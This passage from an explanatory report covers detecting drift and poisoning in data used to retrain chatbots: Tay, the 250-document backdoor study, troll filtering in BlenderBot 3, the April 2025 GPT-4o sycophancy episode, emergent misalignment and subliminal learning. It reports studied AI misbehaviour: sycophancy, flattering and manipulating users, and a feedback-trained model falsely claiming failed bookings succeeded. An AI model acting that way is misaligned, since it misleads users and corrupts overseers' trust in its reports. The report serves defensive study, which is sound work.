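| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% of the rest | 10.7% | 13.5% | 7 | 39 minutes |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 3% of the rest | 3.5% | 5.4% | 8 | 33 minutes |

The classifier that misses half of the abuse raises the alarm slightly earlier than the one that catches 80%, because it flags far fewer harmless messages. A moderator removing abuse would usually prefer the one that catches more, but a strict cut-off can be better for detecting a shift, as long as the classifier's errors remain stable. If users take up a new slang word that the classifier mistakes for an insult, for example, the flagged share rises without any increase in abuse.

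### Messages that are not independent

The least realistic assumption is probably that messages are independent. Xie and colleagues point out that people's behaviour on social networks depends on their own past and on their friends. Weiß (2017) says in *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes* that methods for monitoring categories, such as abusive and not abusive, usually assume independence as well, and argues that a continuous monitor has to account for the dependence.

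Suppose abusive messages come in runs of ten from the same user. A normal hour still contains 60 of them on average, but they come from six users instead of sixty. The standard deviation of the hourly count rises from 7.7 to about 24, and z after the shift falls from 31 to about 10. The hourly check still detects the shift easily.

The cumulative sum is affected much more, because ten abusive messages in a row add 16.1 to W, which is enough for a single user to trigger the alarm. With six such users in a normal hour, the developer would get about six false alarms an hour instead of at most one every 23 days. In practice, other people's messages would arrive between the abusive ones and bring W down a little. If each abuser sent a message every ten seconds, one alone would no longer trigger the alarm, but two at the same time would.

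The developer can reduce the problem by letting each user add to W only once an hour. This does not help when many users act together, because each of them still counts separately. The developer can also run the detector on several weeks of past messages and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough to investigate. Tay had no such history on Twitter on its first day, so Microsoft would have had to guess a threshold and correct it during the day.

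Uneven traffic is less of a concern. If Tay had received only 600 messages an hour, the cumulative sum would still have needed about 363 messages, or 36 minutes, and the hourly z would have been about 10.

### Three possible Tays

How much harm such an alarm could have prevented depends on how Tay learned, which Microsoft never disclosed.

Suppose first that Microsoft retrained Tay overnight on the day's messages. The batch would contain about 2,600 abusive messages instead of the expected 960, so z would be more than 50. PSI would be only about 0.02, because the nine normal hours would dilute the seven abusive ones. The noisy classifier and the one-hour delay wouldn't matter much, since the developer would have until midnight to act. The training gate could keep Tay from learning from the abusive hours by holding the whole batch, or only the part that arrived after the shift.

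If Tay learned from each message, it would already have changed by the time of the alarm. With a perfect classifier, it would have learned from about 18 abusive messages since the start of the shift. With the classifier that catches 90%, the number would be more than 80, and with the one that catches 80%, almost 200. The developer could stop the learning and restore a copy saved before the cumulative sum W was last at zero, which is a reasonable estimate of when the shift began. A safer design would hold every message for an hour before Tay learned from it. That would cover the delay in every row of the table, but the chatbot would always be an hour behind its users.

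Finally, Tay may have repeated users' words because of a fixed rule, as Thomas and Ottenheimer believed. In that case a training gate would not stop the repetition. The first dictated tweet would appear seconds after the command, before any detector had enough messages to raise an alarm. The alarm might prompt an engineer to look for the rule, but someone reading Tay's public tweets could have found the problem just as quickly, without comparing any data.

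## Finding coordinated and malicious contributors

The tests described so far compare a whole batch with its reference data, so they work best when much of the batch has changed. Someone who wants to poison a model may need only a few hundred texts, too few to noticeably change an average. The developer can often find such texts more easily by comparing the accounts that supplied the batch, because harmful messages that make up only one in ten thousand overall may still be typical of the accounts that sent them.

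### Why whole-batch tests miss rare texts

Suppose 1 in 10,000 texts in a batch is harmful and the rest resemble the reference data. By the formula 1/2 + e/2, the best possible classifier can tell the two sets apart with an accuracy of only 50.005%. For an even chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs

n = (1.645 / 0.0001)² ≈ 270 million held-out texts.

Half of them come from the batch, so the developer would have collected about 13,500 harmful texts by then. MMD has the same weakness.

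The task is much easier if the harmful texts share a known feature, such as a phrase, that never occurs in normal data. If 1 in 10,000 texts is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Searching the whole batch for the phrase would find every copy. Even if the phrase also occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, so that the attack only doubles its frequency, about 80,000 texts in each set give a 50% chance of detecting the rise.

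The difficulty is knowing which phrase to look for. Listing every phrase missing from the reference data doesn't help much, because an ordinary batch is full of new names, typing errors and quotations.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiments to date on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to study backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the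 smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to retraining on user data. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

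The researchers tested only simple backdoors, such as producing gibberish or switching language, and more complex behaviours may require more data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean data weakened the one they examined. They also assumed an attacker who can write training examples freely. A chatbot's users control their own messages but influence its replies only indirectly, so the figure of 250 does not transfer directly to a chatbot's logs.

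If the number of poisoned texts an attack needs is nearly constant, it is harder to detect in a larger batch. With k poisoned texts in a batch of N, the harmful share is k/N, and the accuracy test needs (1.645N/k)² held-out texts. When k = 250 and N exceeds about 46,000, that is more texts than the batch and an equal amount of reference data contain together, even if the developer sets none aside to train the classifier. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned in January 2024 that training sets are also far too large for people to monitor and filter, and that no defence against poisoning is foolproof.

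### Comparing accounts

The developer can start by calculating each account's share of the messages in the batch. Some people write a lot, so a change in the pattern is more informative than a high share. If the 20 busiest accounts usually write 1% of the messages and now write 10%, someone should read what they wrote.

People who follow the same instructions often send similar messages within a short time. To find such bursts, the developer can link messages with nearly the same embedding or many of the same word sequences, then count how many accounts sent them and over how many hours. Two hundred accounts that send almost the same message within an hour may be coordinating an attack, but they may also belong to students with the same homework, so coordination alone does not show malice.

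Account age can help distinguish these cases. A burst from accounts that were all opened on the same day is harder to explain innocently. But a product launch also brings in many new users, and on Tay's first day every user was new to it, so the only account age Microsoft could have checked was that of their Twitter accounts.

A developer can cap each account's influence without deciding who is malicious. Suppose ordinary users contribute 90,000 messages to a batch, with no more than 20 from any one user, and 20 attackers contribute 500 each. The attackers then supply 10% of the batch. If the developer keeps at most 20 messages per account, the attackers' 10,000 messages fall to 400, or 0.4% of the batch. To get back to 10%, they would need 500 accounts instead of 20.

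The same cap would barely hinder an attack that needs only 250 texts, because 13 accounts could supply them. A cap of one message per account would require 250 accounts, but it would also discard most of the honest data. Caps are therefore better at preventing a few users from dominating a batch than at keeping out a small amount of poisoned text.

Preferring many light contributors to a few heavy ones may also improve the model. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from 10. The model trained on more users did better in tests based on real users' requests. The comparison was about diversity and involved no attackers, but it suggests that a developer loses little by spreading the data across many users.

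### Testing what the data does to a model

Another defence measures how data affects the model, regardless of who sent it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a popular spam filter useless. One proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains the filter with and without a new message and compares the results on other messages. If the message makes the filter much worse, the developer leaves it out. Nelson and colleagues report that this considerably reduced the effect of their broadest attack.

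Each trial of RONI used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages. A small training set makes sense because one message among 20 can change the filter noticeably, while one among 10,000 usually can't. Testing a language model this way takes much more computation. A developer with 100,000 users can't fine-tune a large model once for each user, but could test groups of accounts on a small model.

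The larger problem is that RONI can detect poisoned data only if the damage shows up on the trusted set. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well on standard tests as models trained without poison, because the bad behaviour appeared only after the trigger. A developer who used RONI with those tests would have accepted the poisoned data.

### Helpers and trolls in Meta's BlenderBot 3

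Meta faced the problem of malicious users when it put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022), the report on the system, mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason if they disliked it. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches, never after individual messages, and to use the time between batches to filter the data by user.

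The plan drew on experiments by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by two kinds of simulated user, honest "helpers" and malicious "trolls". Their simplest user-level filter works like this:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict the labels.
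3. Calculate how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions.
4. Remove all the data from users who disagree too often.

Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and each user has labelled ten messages. A helper who labels every message correctly disagrees with the classifier on one message on average. A troll who reverses 80% of the labels disagrees on an average of 7.4 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 per message). If the developer removes everyone with five or more disagreements, and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the filter wrongly removes 0.2% of helpers and misses 2% of trolls. A filter that checked each label separately would discard 10% of the correct labels.

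However, the classifier also learns from the trolls, so the filter works worst when there are the most trolls to remove. If they reduce the classifier's accuracy to 69%, the same rule removes 17% of helpers and misses 14% of trolls.

In the experiments, half the users were trolls. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. The table shows the error rate of the final classifier on correctly labelled messages.

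| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls send only disguised unsafe messages and label them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove doubtful examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove doubtful users, then doubtful examples from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Judge each example partly by its user's other examples | 4% | 15% | 30% |
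| Remove exactly the trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of removal reduced the error from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% that perfect knowledge of the trolls would have allowed. Removing whole users was less effective because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. The best filter was wasteful, as only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

Every filter made matters worse when the trolls sent disguised unsafe messages and called them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. This case is the closest to training on raw conversations, where users don't label their messages and the developer treats them all as acceptable by default.

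The researchers also tried two of the filters on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, after paid workers had checked the messages. Taking a user's other messages into account again helped identify the bad ones. This was a small test of detection, and the researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the result.

Meta's next study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), did use the data for retraining. The researchers collected 353,000 conversations from the public website. About 30% of participants had conversations that an automatic classifier labeled adversarial. The researchers used visitors' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether a reply is good. Removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

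Trusted labels made a much larger difference. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings by paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this only to 89.2%. The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3% for the original, but the troll filter accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers trained a smaller version on everything users had written, without selecting the good messages, its score fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

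### More recent work on filtering

Later studies have found that filtering matters even when nobody is trying to cause harm. Jin and colleagues used people's follow-up messages to revise a model's replies, then trained the model to prefer the revisions. Without filtering, this improved the model by 2.5 points in tests based on real users and 3.3 points in standard tests. When they discarded poor revisions using a reward model, the gains rose to 23.4 and 17.7 points.

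Some harmful feedback comes from users who are pleased with the result. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone praises a model for replies that break its safety rules. Conversely, *WildReward* (2026), which built a data set of about 186,000 rated replies, found that people often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request, much as Han and colleagues had found with Meta's heart reactions.

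Polite users can mislead a retrained model just as malicious ones can. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models attempt tasks such as online shopping and retrained them every night on the day's attempts that a filter had accepted as successful. One version of the filter counted polite thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, the correlation between the share of failed attempts in the training data and the model's final performance was −0.81. In customer-service tasks, where customers couldn't see whether the work had been done, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which customers had thanked the model. A search for malicious accounts would not have flagged these customers. The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

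### Who is removed by mistake

These filters may mistake unusual users for malicious ones. People who write in a minority dialect, or who sincerely dislike what most users like, also disagree with a classifier trained on the majority. Ju and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when there were no trolls. Most of their filters still removed some helpers, and the final error rose from 4% to 5% or 6%. The researchers worked only with English and did not report whether some groups lost more data than others.

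In the earlier example, if the classifier is wrong about 10% of ordinary messages but 40% of those in a dialect, the rule of five disagreements in ten removes 0.2% of honest users in general and 37% of honest dialect speakers. If trolls are rare, most of the removed users will be honest. With 100 trolls among 100,000 users, the rule would remove about 98 trolls and at least 160 honest users. Losing 160 honest users at random would hardly affect training, but losing a third of a small community could change how the model treats that community.

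The developer could set a separate threshold for each dialect. Removing dialect speakers only after eight disagreements lowers the share of honest ones removed to about 1%, but the filter then catches only 11% of trolls who write in the dialect. Improving the classifier on that dialect would reduce both errors, as would waiting until each user has supplied more labels.

Developers can also use milder filters. Judging each example partly by its user's record did not raise the model's error when all users were honest, but in several tests it removed fewer trolls' examples than some harsher methods. A cap on each account's contributions treats all accounts alike, whatever their users write. With any filter, developers should compare removal rates across languages and user groups and have people read a sample of the rejected messages.

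Sincere users with unusual tastes need a different kind of protection, because a filter based on average taste could mistake their ratings for noise. In a sample of 5,000 users, Jin and colleagues found that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. Their filter protects unusual tastes by judging a revision against a summary of what that user has liked in the past. But the summary for someone who constantly asks for abuse will include that preference, so the developer still needs a fixed limit on what the model may learn from anyone.

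Rude users can give honest feedback. Xu and colleagues asked paid workers to check replies from adversarial conversations and found that 80.9% of those with a thumbs up were good, compared with 76.6% of unrated ones. They concluded that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine. A developer can therefore exclude a person's insults from training and still use their ratings.

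## Detecting a change in users' ratings

Users' ratings may change even when the conversations in a batch look just like the reference data. Comparing the texts can't reveal this kind of concept shift, because the difference is in which replies earn a reward. Such a shift happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, although OpenAI caused at least part of it by changing its training signals.

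### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

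OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals or an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

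OpenAI's shorter post from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that the company normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on the longer post, the blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. OpenAI's two posts don't make clear how earlier versions had used them.

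OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the A/B results over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because one of its measures was thumbs up and thumbs down. A model that had learned to win approval without becoming more useful would have done well on that measure.

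OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Whether this was training-data drift

The change was a concept shift if the data includes each reply's score, because the same reply could get a different score once OpenAI had added the new signal. If the data is only text, nothing OpenAI published shows that it drifted. The fresher data may have changed the text too, but the company gave no details.

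A hypothetical example shows how the mix of signals can reverse what a model learns. A user says something false. One reply corrects the mistake and another agrees with it. The primary signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.5, while a model that predicts thumbs gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the correction leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.3 − 0.7w

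Without the thumbs ratings, the correction scores 0.3 higher than the agreeing reply. Giving the ratings a weight of 30% reduces that difference to 0.09, and above 43% the agreeing reply scores higher. A developer who raised the weight from 30% to 50% would therefore start rewarding agreement with false statements, even if every message, reply and rating stayed the same.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies during training, and the reward signal scores these as well as users' logged conversations. A training gate therefore has to check both the batch and the reward signal.

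### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply agrees with the user and the other does not, and they are otherwise about equally good. Trained raters choose the agreeing reply 50% of the time, and users choose it 60% of the time. Against a fixed benchmark of 50%,

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 9

If the 50% is an estimate from another 2,000 ratings, z is still 6.4. Both z values assume independent ratings. PSI for the choices is 0.04, well below its usual threshold.

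A comparison of the texts shows nothing, because both groups judged the same pairs.

The developer would usually turn such choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B)])

The trained raters' choices imply equal rewards for agreeing and disagreeing, while the users' choices imply a bonus for agreeing of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

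Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a developer trains on such a reward. In the standard method, training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Ideally, each reply's probability changes in proportion to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training. If every agreeing reply has the same bonus of 0.41, then

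odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^β

A model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5. Real training won't match these figures exactly, but they show how a modest preference among users can make a model agree much more often.

The 50% benchmark may not be neutral. Earlier research cited by Shapira and colleagues found that human raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Comparing users with trained raters shows how the two groups differ, but it can miss a bias they share.

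### Scoring the same replies with both signals

The developer can also compare the old and new reward signals directly, before training and without collecting more ratings. This requires a fixed set of prompts and replies that differ in the behaviour of interest.

Shapira and colleagues built such a set from factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic where agreement was scored higher, and less so where correction was.

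Their experiment did not compare two versions of one company's reward, but a developer could use the same set for that. Suppose the old signal favours agreement on 150 of 500 prompts and the new one on 190. Because both signals score the same replies, only the prompts on which they disagree matter. If 60 prompts switched towards agreement and 20 switched away from it, McNemar's test gives

z = (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) ≈ 4.5

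Treating 30% and 38% as results from two separate sets of prompts would give a z of only 2.7.

The developer should compare the highest scores as well as the averages. Even if replies that correct the user score better on average, a few replies that agree with the user and get extremely high rewards can make a model more sycophantic under strong training.

### Finding out what ratings favour

A developer who tests only for agreement may miss a new preference for jokes or long lists. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method that finds such preferences without a list of suspects. It works on pairs of replies in three steps:

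1. Subtract one reply's embedding from the other's, and train a small neural network to describe each difference with about four active features out of 32.
2. Have a language model name each feature from examples, and keep the names that also fit other pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when the difference in length stays constant.

The third step controls for length because raters often prefer longer replies, which could make any feature common in long replies look popular. A developer who suspects that length itself has become more popular can leave out this control.

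The researchers applied the method to seven data sets. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Flippant jokes improved a reply's chances on LMArena and Reddit but reduced them in HH-RLHF, a set of ratings that Anthropic released. A developer who changed the mix of these sources would therefore change what the model is rewarded for, even if no rater's preferences changed.

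A preference estimated from ratings may not explain why raters chose as they did. In one data set, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability had mostly been irrelevant to the question. A model could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

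A preference for agreement is harder for this method to find than a preference for formatting, because agreement depends on the user's message as well as the reply. The reply "Taxes should rise" agrees with one user and contradicts another. The method embeds only the replies, since adding the prompts did not improve its predictions. If users on both sides reward agreement, neither opinion will look popular overall. The developer therefore needs a person or a language model to read the user's message and mark which reply agrees with it. The method is incomplete for other preferences too. On average, its features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

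An audit can also identify which ratings to correct. Movva and colleagues found LMArena pairs in which users had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and reversed the choice in up to 1,000 of them. Training on the corrected data raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) and barely changed its results on other tests.

### Checking who rates

The users' 60% in the worked example could reflect a change in who is rating rather than a change in anyone's preferences. For example, half the raters might be existing users who choose the agreeing reply 50% of the time, and the other half new users who choose it 70% of the time. The developer can distinguish between these explanations by comparing the same people's ratings over time and breaking down the results by user group.

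Without such a breakdown, a trend in ratings is hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had submitted with feedback. Conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, or to leave personal decisions and moral judgements to Claude, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model, users' growing trust in AI, or a change in who gave feedback.

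Different signals also come from different situations. Han and colleagues used heart reactions, which are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot. People often give them to end a conversation warmly. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, where an automatic method found dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Replacing hearts with complaints would therefore make the reward depend on failed tasks instead of affectionate conversations.

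People may also judge replies to their own messages differently from replies to other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. They did not test this. One result from Movva and colleagues is weak evidence for the conjecture. Votes on Reddit, which come mostly from people who didn't ask the question, favoured critical replies. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the message, so shifting weight to them from trained raters' judgments could increase sycophancy for this reason alone.

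Trained raters can change too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress or distressing work could alter which replies raters prefer. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift together, and averaging more of them would not remove the bias. The hypothesis has no experimental results yet, but a developer can easily check for such a shift by giving raters the same small set of pairs every few weeks and comparing their answers.

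### Models trained to please simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which tested what such training could do. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-style conversations, travel and other bookings, advice on risky actions, and politics.

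Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted to hear that, and agreed with extreme political views. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who could not see the error rewarded the false claim.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and treated everyone else normally. Such a small group would hardly affect an overall comparison of ratings. If 2% of users always chose the agreeing reply and the rest chose it half the time, it would be chosen 51% of the time overall, and z for 2,000 pairs would be 0.9. The 40 pairs rated by that group would give a z of 6.3, but the developer would first have to know which users to look at.

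Standard tests did not detect most of the damage. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and in the 2% case they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the retrained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of booking at all.

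Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The study shows that a model can find and exploit such users, but it did not measure how many real users would give this kind of feedback.

### Whether ratings show what users want

Han and colleagues argue for using users' ratings because trained raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and ordinary users may care about other things. In Meta's data, people whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot again in the second week. This is some evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing mood, but people who depend on a chatbot in an unhealthy way will also return to it.

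Complaints may be more reliable than praise. Wang and colleagues improved two models by training them to avoid replies that had dissatisfied users. Even after its failed update, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, though the justified refusals mentioned earlier are an exception.

Evidence from Claude supports the opposing view, that ratings are a short-term signal and can mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs up more often than average. Some people who had sent personal messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". However, these cases are descriptive, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They also accept that some people may want to defer to an AI.

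The two sides differ mainly over whether users would stand by their ratings later. A developer could test this by asking people to rate the same replies again after a week. If approval fell more for flattering replies than for corrections, users had at first overrated flattery. If it did not, penalising agreement would mean overruling users' settled preferences, and the developer would have to justify that on other grounds, such as accuracy or safety.

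## Predicting from the data how the model will change

The checks described so far can show that users' messages or ratings have changed. Before training, a developer also needs to know how the new data will change the model's behavior, and the size of the shift in the data is a poor guide to this. In 2025, researchers found that training on a narrow set of flawed examples can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and that training on lists of numbers can make a model prefer owls. Others have since tried to predict such effects before training, either by running the data through the model or by having a language model read it.

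### Why a small shift can have a large effect

Let g be the gradient of the model's error on a new batch, a list showing how fast the error rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg. Now let φ be a behaviour, such as the chance of a dishonest answer, and let ∇φ list how fast it rises with each weight. One step changes the behaviour by about

change in φ ≈ −η (∇φ · g)

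The dot product multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, so it depends on their directions as well as their sizes. Suppose one new batch moves g by 10 units at right angles to ∇φ, and another moves it by 1 unit directly against ∇φ. To a first approximation, only the second shift changes the behaviour, even though the first is ten times as large.

Two-sample tests are less directly related to the model's behaviour, because they measure distances between texts or embeddings, and these distances may barely change when a sentence is negated. The formula holds only for a small step, and training takes many steps, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out how large the effects can be.

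### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then produced answers about harming people and taking over the world when given unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and did not see it in a model trained on secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because their results were interesting, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

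Both training sets consisted of code, so a measure of topic or language would have shown little difference between them. Either set would have looked very different from ordinary chat.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on their own benchmark and by 23 points on a test of deception. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the affected models had on average learned 93% of the coding task. A developer could have stopped training at that checkpoint, but only by testing for misalignment throughout training.

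Smaller models are also vulnerable when trained on other data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on wrong but harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport. When the training data was about mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the effect was stronger when the model had assigned the wrong answers a lower probability before training, with a correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

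A new fact in live data, such as Messi's move to Miami, can contradict what a model has learned, just as an error can. To study such contradictions, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed 12 facts, one at a time, and wrote two kinds of training data for each. For the first kind, they had a model assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the fact was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to accept the new fact more fully. All the changed facts were false, so the risk from true updates is still an inference.

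Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did check for such a loss and found little.

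*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the one model tested, a fixed amount of bad data had a stronger effect when it covered more topics. If this holds for other models, the more harmful data may also be harder for drift tests to detect, because bad data spread over many topics changes the data on each topic less.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that data can also pass on a trait that a reader would not notice in it. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student developed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 samples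 for each student in their own version of the experiment. They also noted that code and written reasoning can carry a trait in the same way.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with Pythia, a family of small open models. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much higher that probability typically was.

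| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it can happen without them, although the effect was then usually tiny.

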